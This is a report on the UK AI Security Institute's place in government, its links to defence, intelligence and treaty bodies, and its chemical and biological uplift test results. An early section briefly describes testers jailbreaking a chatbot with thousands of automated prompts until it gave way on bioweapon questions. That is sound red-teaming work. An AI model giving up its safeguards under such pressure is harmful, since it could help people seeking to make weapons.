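# The UK AI Security Institute's place in government and its links to national-security bodies

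## The institute, the security bodies and the two treaties

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models for serious dangers, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates national-security policy. AISI's website still lists DSIT as its parent.

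What the institute learns about chemical and biological risk could matter to two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Foreign Office diplomats speak for the UK at the treaty meetings, and the government's leading experts on actual weapons are in a defence laboratory and the intelligence agencies. A test result therefore has to pass between several departments before it can affect what a British delegate says in Geneva or The Hague. Whether it can get that far depends partly on law and paperwork, and partly on which department the institute belongs to.

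### What the institute does

The institute's staff test models before and after companies release them, attack the models' safeguards, publish part of their research and brief governments. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such attack, in which four specialists asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until the safeguard failed. The institute reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them. The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to an answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

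The AI Security Institute is small by Whitehall standards but large for its field. Its *About* page, written before the move, gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, so the headcount is approximate. It also reported total government backing of £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for the institute's American counterpart. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026.

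Chemical and biological risk is an established part of the institute's remit. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT, listed it alongside cyber risk, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute publishes less about its methods in this area than in any other. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes "dual-use science", meaning AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks and the misuse that could follow, but omits all detail of that work, according to a footnote.

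The institute advises and tests but has no power to regulate. DSIT's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that it would not set regulation, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Ministers have kept to that. When a peer asked in October 2025 about giving the institute binding functions, Lloyd replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan took the same position in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as an uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When a member said that the UK does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines, he answered that most British regimes check compliance after release, and that the institute adds an understanding of the models before release.

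The institute cannot compel companies to disclose information, so it depends on them agreeing to give it access. Accounts differ on how much access it gets. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Because it relies on companies' goodwill, the institute has a reason to be careful about who else sees its test results.

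### The security bodies and their ministers

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Dstl's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory* page describes it as an executive agency, meaning it has its own management but remains part of the ministry. It answers to the Defence Secretary, a post Wes Streeting took in the reshuffle set out in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* reports about 4,800 staff at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, and lists chemical and biological defence among Dstl's critical capabilities. According to Dstl's *The Truth About Porton Down*, the UK closed its chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1950s, and Porton Down's scientists have worked on countermeasures since.

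MI5, formally the Security Service, is the UK's domestic intelligence agency. The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which the government launched in 2026, is based there. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has authority over MI5 and personally signs the warrants for its most intrusive work, according to MI5's *Law and Governance*. But the *Security Service Act 1989* puts its operations under a Director-General, whom the Secretary of State appoints. The Director-General reports every year to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary, according to MI5's *Director General* page. A Home Office minister described the same division of responsibilities to MPs, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (2001).

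GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, intercepts communications and protects the government's own. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) deals with the public and industry, and a minister described it as the national technical authority for cyber-security, including AI (Hansard, 2025). GCHQ and MI6, the overseas intelligence service, both answer to the Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband.

The Cabinet Office's national-security staff coordinate by preparing the papers on which ministers take collective decisions and trying to settle disagreements between departments beforehand. Their head, the National Security Adviser, reports to the Prime Minister. They also have some money to direct, because in April 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, moved management of the cross-government Integrated Security Fund from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office (Hansard, 2026). The department's own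 minister is Louise Haigh, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Home Office.

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office) employs the counter-proliferation and arms-control staff. They work to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they instruct and often lead the UK's delegations to treaty meetings. Miliband is the minister for both these staff and GCHQ, but that does not entitle diplomats to read GCHQ's reports.

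The institute comes under Haigh's department. Narayan, who holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, oversees it day to day. Nobody below the Prime Minister is in charge of the institute, Porton Down, MI5 and the treaty staff together.

### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. Under the BWC, legality depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but may not keep the same culture for use as a weapon. The ban covers agents of any origin, so it already applies to an organism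 designed with an AI model.

BWC members meet in Geneva every year, with a larger review conference roughly every five years. They work by consensus, which in practice lets one delegation block a text. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

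The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) dates from 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. Here too, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack. Members must declare the chemicals named on three lists, but a new poison on none of them is still illegal as a weapon.

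This treaty has a permanent staff to enforce it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects declarations from members and sends inspectors to check them. All members meet once a year, and a 41-member Executive Council handles business in between. Members look for consensus but can vote, and matters of substance need a two-thirds majority. In 2021 they voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights.

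The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty has none, partly for technical reasons. A military-scale chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and recognisable ingredients, which an inspector can check against a factory's records. A biological arsenal can start from a vial and be grown in the fermenters that make vaccines. A violator can also destroy the stock and grow it again later, so an inspector who finds nothing has learned little.

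The other reasons are political. In 1972 the Soviet government would not accept inspectors on its soil, and Western governments, doubting that germ weapons had much military value, settled for a treaty without inspections. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators tried to add declarations and site visits to the treaty. The United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. The CWC's negotiators finished as the Cold War ended, and the chemical industry helped them design inspections it could accept.

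Both treaties require their members to take account of new science when they review how the treaty is working, so the institute's findings could inform those reviews. Its testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources. A state could include an uplift figure in a working paper, the document it uses to present facts or proposals to the other members. But a sufficiently detailed finding might also help somebody make a weapon. Specialists call this an information hazard, and it gives the institute a reason to withhold the results that would be most informative to a treaty meeting.

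### What a host department controls

A host department supplies a minister, who answers to Parliament for the institute and can tell it what to work on. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister then responsible reported instructing the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from. In the same letter, the minister announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The department also argues for the institute's budget with the Treasury and applies the civil service's rules on hiring and pay. Under those rules, The New York Times reported, staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many had given up pay packages worth millions.

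Routine access to papers is harder to see from outside and may matter more. Officials in a department receive its drafts, attend its meetings and hear early what worries its ministers. An institute within the science department would have this kind of access to science and technology policy. An institute within the Cabinet Office would be closer to national security papers, but might not receive them.

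No host department can order MI5 or GCHQ to hand over intelligence, direct Dstl's scientists, decide what the UK says at a treaty meeting, or make a company give access to a model. People's roles can also cross departments. While the institute was still in DSIT, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute a route to Downing Street outside its own department.

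Departments also differ in influence. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, judged that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government. It also warned that moving responsibilities between departments creates uncertainty and reduces focus. Moving the AI Security Institute to another department could therefore strengthen it over several years but slow it down in the first year.

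### Kinds of link, and who may read what

Ministers and the institute both use the word "partnership" freely. The ministerial statement of February 2025 in Hansard named Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (a government-backed research programme) and the national-security community as partners. The AI Security Institute's research agenda lists much the same partners. "Partnership" could mean anything from a signed document to an occasional telephone call, so it helps to separate three kinds of link.

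**A formal agreement** is a document, usually a memorandum of understanding, that sets out who will do what and on what terms. The institute has one with Google DeepMind for research. An agreement like this between two government departments is normally not a contract, because both are parts of the Crown and the Crown cannot sue itself. It still records what each department expects of the other and remains in place when staff change, but it does not prove that any work followed.

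**Shared or seconded staff** are people who work in two bodies at once, or who work temporarily in one while keeping a job in the other. Leung has been shared since the autumn, as both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the arrangement. Former employees are a weaker link. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in the first half of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Someone with that career knows whom to contact at the agency and how it works, but does not bring its current files.

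**Shared data or tasking** means that one body gives another material to use or asks it to do work. In one documented case, on crime, the institute's staff worked with other parts of government to write questions a criminal might ask, run them on a range of models and have another model grade how much help each answer gave. Of the three kinds, this is the most direct evidence that a link has a practical effect, but it is also the kind governments are least likely to publish where weapons are concerned.

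Any of the three can exist without the others, but all three depend on clearance when the material is secret. The two main levels of UK security clearance are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. It involves checks of criminal records, finances and MI5's files. DV allows regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, which includes much intelligence reporting, and adds a long interview, enquiries with referees and a closer review of finances. Vetting officers usually expect about five years' UK residence for SC and ten for DV, which is awkward for an institute that recruits from American universities and companies.

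People cannot apply for security clearance themselves; an employer has to sponsor them. Under the changes of July 2026, the vetting service moves to a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which is at arm's length but within the Cabinet Office family, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute and the vetting service therefore have the same parent department, but this is no reason to expect easier vetting. Even with Developed Vetting (DV), a person may read a particular report only if their work requires it, and the body that owns the report has a large say in whether it does.

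### Four questions about every link

The same four questions apply to the institute's dealings with Dstl, the intelligence agencies, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office.

1. What does the link formally rest on? It might be a statute, a signed agreement, a minister's announcement or nothing that anyone has published. An announcement is enough to show intention, and an agreement shows that somebody worked out terms.
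2. What passes along it, and in which direction? Porton Down's scientists could help the institute design a test without ever seeing the results. The institute could send results to the Foreign Office and never hear what the diplomats needed to know.
3. What public evidence shows it working? A joint publication or a named piece of work counts for more than a list of partners. Silence counts for little either way, because officials would keep quiet about a productive exchange on biological weapons and would have nothing to announce if there were none.
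4. Did the host department make a difference? This needs a comparison between the years in DSIT and the months since July 2026. A link that began under DSIT and carried on unchanged probably never depended on the host. One that appeared after the move might owe something to the Cabinet Office, or it might have been coming anyway, given how fast the models were improving.

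## The science department as first home, 2023 to 2026

The institute began as a scheme to help Britain build and use AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The money would go on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Safety came into the plan mostly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public. The likeliest explanation for placing the Taskforce in DSIT is that these aims suited the department, which was about two months old and handled technology policy and research funding. The founding documents give no reason for the choice.

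In June Sunak made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the Taskforce, and safety research for an autumn summit became an early priority. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also reported that leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. The New York Times traced the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even these executives. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told MPs that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

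The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park, but the institute took on only part of its mission. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability stayed in DSIT as policy work. The institute therefore remained in the department without the aims that best explained its place there. Research still tied it to DSIT, which funded the institute out of research and development money and gave it priority on publicly funded supercomputers.

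### Reporting lines, money and hiring

Hogarth, who was unpaid, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, but the Taskforce's spending went through the department in the usual way. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, was the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for spending. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce, and the usual Treasury controls applied.

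The joint reporting line gave Hogarth access to the Prime Minister that the head of a unit inside a department would not normally have, but it came with his appointment and had no basis in statute. DSIT kept him as chair when it set up the institute, but the founding paper did not mention the joint line. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the institute simply as a DSIT directorate.

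DSIT promised in 2023 to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. DSIT (2025) later planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it described as maintaining current operations. That is a cash cut of about 9 per cent, followed by three years with no allowance for inflation. The £240 million for those four years was less than 0.5 per cent of the plan's research spending. DSIT also kept the right to move money between years and to withdraw it from work that performed poorly.

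Money was a problem in recruitment too. Hogarth told peers that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023).

Ordinary civil service recruitment, which normally requires fair and open competition, was also too slow for AI researchers, who expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments and can make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The commission piloted "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the selection process met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the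 appointments, expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance for exceptions, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). At least one senior job, advertised in AISI's *Workstream Lead*, was also outside the pay framework for government digital staff.

DSIT made the case for these terms, but they did not depend on the host being a science department. The commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations, so another department could probably have obtained them too.

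### Security officials on the 2023 advisory board

Security officials were advising the Taskforce 17 months before the word "security" entered the institute's name. In September 2023 the Taskforce announced an external advisory board of seven people, three of whom held intelligence or national-security posts:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security
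- Alex van Someren, Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were also members, as was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP and senior figure in the medical profession. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, was vice-chair. Neither the Foreign Office nor the Ministry of Defence had a seat.

Hogarth explained the board's balance to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that month (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, he replied that more members would follow. He said the Taskforce had chosen to deal with national-security risks first because people in the field were warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wanted its AI researchers to work with government experts who had spent their careers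 on those threats.

The institute inherited the board, and Keast-Butler and Collins were still members in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Their membership gave GCHQ and the Cabinet Office's national-security staff a chance to comment on the institute's priorities. It does not show that the researchers saw any intelligence or that the agencies used their results.

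There is firmer evidence that secret material reached the government's wider work on AI. Before the summit, ministers published a paper on AI risks that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, added that the paper included previously classified information.

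DSIT also gave national security as a reason for having a government institute. It argued in the founding paper that only governments could run national-security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the Lords committee that such tests could also have legal consequences for private bodies. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. Hogarth reported that its work on misuse was concentrating on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattack.

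### The change of name in February 2025

Seven months after Labour took office, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and defence leaders. Ten days later he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The table compares the UK government's Munich press release (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*) with the written statement on UK Parliament's website and the letter (Kyle, 2025).

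| Subject | Munich, 14 February | Written statement, 24 February | Letter, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl | Institute "will" partner with it to assess frontier AI risks | Institute "will" partner with it | Staff already "collaborate closely" with it on dual-use science |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research and National Cyber Security Centre | Institute will work with both | Institute will work with both | Institute works with both |
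| Criminal misuse team | Will start, with the Home Office | Will start, with the Home Office | Has started, with the Home Office |
| Models to test | No commitment | Any origin, open or closed | Any origin, open or closed |
| Sharing research with allies | No commitment | Promised | No commitment |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside the institute's focus | Outside its focus; DSIT covers bias elsewhere | Outside its focus; DSIT covers them elsewhere |

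Kyle described the partnership with Dstl as still to come in the written statement, but as already under way in a letter of the same date. The two bodies were probably already working together, which would mean the announcement made the link sound newer than it was. He did not mention a signed agreement or a start date in any of the three documents.

The institute had links to the Laboratory for AI Security Research before it was renamed. Sims, reporting on the laboratory's launch for *Security Matters*, listed the AI Safety Institute among the contributing partners, alongside GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, Dstl and the Foreign Office. The government initially provided £8.22 million, mainly to improve the country's cyber defences.

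One early subject of the new criminal misuse team's work with the Home Office was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The team would look for ways to stop abusers using the technology, while the government legislated against owning AI tools built to make such images. Kyle gave much less detail about what the institute would do with the intelligence and defence bodies.

Kyle dropped bias from the institute's work. At the launch in 2023, ministers had promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. DSIT had also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate. Kyle now assigned bias to other DSIT work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination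 in AI systems.

### How much of the work changed

Kyle said in Munich that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change." He went further in the written statement, saying the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had.

The record supports him on chemical, biological and cyber risks. The institute had made them its priorities for misuse testing a year earlier, and it published results on them in May 2024. His instruction to test open models was also a small change, since DSIT had included open-source systems in the institute's scope at the start.

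Going by the founding paper, "always" is wrong about bias, but the institute seems to have neglected the subject well before Kyle removed it. The Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, in October 2023. By February 2024 she was no longer joining as a research director, and Hogarth wrote that the institute would find other ways to work with her. His list of tests that month still included effects on society, which he described as how AI affects its users and what they use it for, but it left out bias. The results the institute published that May covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and systems that act autonomously.

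Research on society continued under the new name. The institute's May 2025 agenda, as summarised in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), included social disruption and the manipulation of opinion alongside cyberattack, crime, dual-use science and loss of human control. Crime is the only one of these subjects that Kyle clearly added. The New York Times reported that the institute also published a study in 2025 finding that chatbots can sway people's political opinions.

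### AI Now's objection

The sharpest public criticism came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the large AI companies. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had worked with the Taskforce in 2023, when she led a collaboration on AI and cybersecurity for the security firm Trail of Bits.

Khlaaf (2025) took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that these models have their own security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that superficial testing, done in the name of security, would clear the models for defence work before they were ready. She called for independent evaluators, insulated from industry partnerships, to test the models to the standard required of safety-critical systems.

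In his letter, Kyle gave a different purpose for working with Dstl, which was to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, including helping to make weapons. He justified the focus on security by citing a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to it. He did not announce that the institute would approve models for military use, and in 2023 DSIT had ruled out certifying any system as safe. Khlaaf was partly objecting to a plan the government had not put forward, although she may have been right about where it was heading.

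Her point about industry is harder to answer. In the same Munich press release, the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated it, but Kyle was still seeking Anthropic's help with public services while being responsible for the body that tested the company's models. The government's best reply is that the institute has to work closely with companies because it depends on them for access, but this does not make it independent in the way Khlaaf wanted.

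### The case for and against a science host

The best evidence in DSIT's favour is the staff it attracted. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Some were able to keep their university posts, such as Yarin Gal, who remained an associate professor at Oxford while serving as research director. An intelligence agency would probably have needed high-level clearance for far more of these people, and the usual residence requirements would have made hiring from abroad difficult.

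A science department may also have been easier for companies and universities to trust. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised the institute at its launch, as did senior figures at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London. Praise in a government press release is weak evidence, but the companies later provided models for testing before release. They might have hesitated longer if the request had come from GCHQ, which has its own uses for weaknesses in software. However, nine companies agreed at Bletchley to government testing two months after the Taskforce announced that GCHQ's director was one of its advisers, which suggests that a link to GCHQ was not a major obstacle.

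The third advantage was freedom to publish. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety involving 30 countries. It also offers recruits the chance to publish and to collaborate with outsiders. But The New York Times reported that it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The freedom to publish is less of an advantage in chemical and biological work, where the institute publishes least about its methods.

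At the Lords hearing in September 2023, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the Taskforce but wondered why, if security was the concern, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had its own task force under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Lawrence had chaired a group that collected project ideas for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf. The group had produced none on defence, because such ideas are hard to get from the defence community.

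He also described a trade-off facing any organisation that adopts a new technology. A central group of specialists builds expertise quickly but struggles to spread it, while specialists who work inside operational teams learn what those teams need. DSIT had chosen the central group and acquired AI expertise very fast, but the people who understood weapons, and those who negotiated about them, worked in other departments.

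The advisory board and the partnerships of 2025 partly closed the gap with the security agencies. There is less sign of outreach to arms-control diplomats. Kyle did not mention the Foreign Office in any of his three documents, and the Foreign Office's role in the Laboratory for AI Security Research concerned cyber defence. The institute's founding paper and progress reports mention no dealings with the Foreign Office's treaty staff. The institute's many foreign contacts mostly ran through ministries of technology and commerce. Donelan signed the agreement on joint testing with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and announced a similar partnership with Canada's innovation minister. These channels were well suited to comparing test methods with other AI institutes.

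## What the chemical and biological tests have found

The institute measures chemical and biological risk mainly by giving models problems from laboratory science and comparing their answers with human experts' answers. In biology, the best models overtook the experts in 2024 and were well ahead by the end of 2025. The published results on chemistry are fewer and less detailed. In both subjects, it is less clear how much a model helps an untrained person in a real laboratory.

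The difference between the subjects matters because the two treaties require different evidence. Delegates at a BWC meeting would want to know whether models help people work with living agents and toxins. Delegates at a CWC meeting would want to know whether models help someone make a toxic chemical, including a new one that isn't on the treaty's lists, and a model's score on biology questions is of little use for that.

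### How the institute tests a model

The quickest test is a set of a few hundred written questions. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the institute's staff build one. They prefer open-ended questions to multiple choice, because a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. They also try to avoid questions that a simple web search would answer. For each question, they write guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or wrong. The model usually answers every question five times, in 100 to 400 words, and a second AI model marks the answers.

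Experts check the marking model by grading about 50 answers from each new system themselves. The institute measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when graders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For its finished question sets, alpha is usually between 0.75 and 0.90, which is good enough for comparing models, though some individual marks will be wrong.

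Human experts answer the same questions to provide a baseline, and how the institute pays them can affect their scores. When it offered a bonus for each correct answer, some people typed a short wrong answer to a hard question and moved on. A baseline collected that way would be too low and would overstate how well the models perform relative to experts.

Some of the questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for troubleshooting advice. A separate group includes photographs, for example of a petri dish. Troubleshooting is closer to the help a novice would need, but an expert has still chosen and described the problem. A high score on any of these questions shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but the AI Security Institute wrote that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient". The score does not show that the model can plan a long experiment or that a user could act on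 its advice.

The question sets also involve other parts of government. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that government experts help the institute refine its understanding of who might misuse a model and how, and that the institute sends results back to them. They did not name the experts' departments.

The institute tests planning with "long-form tasks", which ask for step-by-step laboratory instructions that would take an expert several hours to write. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain the method in *Long-Form Tasks* with a harmless example, a plan to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants. A marking model grades each plan ten times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the institute takes the median. The institute calls a plan feasible if it scores 5 or more. A plan that scores lower lacks something essential and would fail.

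Marking is the weak point of this method. In the petunia task, the marking model rated 86 per cent of the plans from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, as feasible. But experts who checked a small sample of the plans it had passed downgraded more than 70 per cent of them. A common fault was that a plan used a generic component where the marking scheme required a named one. Pencharz and colleagues were not sure how much that mattered, so some of the disagreement may have been about how strict the scheme was. The marking model also occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the plan.

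Only a study with human participants measures uplift directly. One group has a model, a comparison group has only the internet, and both get the same time to do the same task. Pencharz and colleagues call this the gold standard. The institute has run several such studies, but they are slow and expensive, so it cannot run one for every new model.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account of the results. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 and does not name them. The main earlier public results date from May 2024, when three of five models performed about as well as experts on more than 600 biology and chemistry questions, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

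The table separates the 2025 results by subject.

| Test | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Experts scored 38%; the best models did up to 60% better | Experts scored 48%; models were "quickly catching up" |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Experts scored 44%; the best models did almost 90% better | Experts scored 38%; no headline figure for models |
| Written laboratory plans | Models produced feasible plans from late 2024 | No separate result |
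| Plasmid design | Models found the DNA sequences but struggled to complete a design | Not applicable |
| Novices writing plans | Odds of a feasible plan 4.7 times as high with a model | No result |

The percentages for models are relative to the experts' scores. A model that did 60 per cent better than the experts on the biology questions scored about 61 per cent, compared with their 38 per cent. In troubleshooting, the best models scored roughly 83 per cent and the experts 44 per cent. Models had improved quickly since 2022, when they did about 40 per cent worse than the experts on the biology questions.

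The experts had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Their scores were low partly because the questions are deliberately difficult and cover a wide range of subjects. The result shows that the best models outperform well-qualified people across a broad range of biology, though a specialist answering questions only on their own subject might still do better.

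The chemistry result is less clear. AISI wrote in its summary that models had outperformed PhD-level experts in "chemistry and biology" on some kinds of expertise, but the 60 per cent figure is for biology. The chemistry experts also scored higher on their questions than the biology experts did on theirs, so a model could know as much chemistry as biology and still have a smaller lead in chemistry.

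The planning results have a similar problem. AISI introduced them as covering both chemistry and biology, but the detailed scores are for three biology tasks. AISI partly addressed the concern about automatic marking by confirming in a laboratory that selected plans were feasible, but it did not report how many plans it had checked.

In mid-2025, models also began to answer questions about photographs better than experts, who scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on three tasks that AISI did not name. This matters for novices, who may not know the right words to describe what they are looking at.

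The models were weaker at designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the right sequences in online databases, even when the instructions did not identify them. But they struggled to complete a whole design, and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI still thought that help from a model might cut the work from weeks to days. The finding applies to models released by October 2025, and newer ones may not have the same weakness.

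In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what these systems can do, but AISI was more cautious about its own figures. It warned that they may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain models for a task and does not give them as much computing power as it could. It also warned that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real conditions, so the figures could overstate the practical danger.

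### Novices with and without a model

The Trends Report's study of novices is the institute's most direct published evidence of uplift. Participants tried to write a laboratory plan for a virology procedure, one group using frontier models and the other using only the internet. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

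The figure compares odds, the number of successes for each failure, so it does not mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34 per cent with a model. If 50 per cent had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 82 per cent. AISI did not give the two success rates or the number of participants, so the practical size of the effect is uncertain.

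The study also measured only the writing of a plan. AISI's general warning about controlled tests applies here, since cost and other practical difficulties can stop a project that looks sound on paper. Pencharz and colleagues had written a year earlier that laboratory work always involves trial and error, and that working out why an experiment failed is likely to be a major obstacle. They did not know whether good written plans would predict success in the laboratory.

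*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an outside trial, tested the laboratory work itself. Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resembled part of a virologist's work but used harmless materials. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In that group, 5.2 per cent finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had the internet alone.

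That is four people against five, so the trial cannot rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results were more favourable to the models:

- On growing cells, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded and 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
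- The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Taking all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models did harm, to 2.62.

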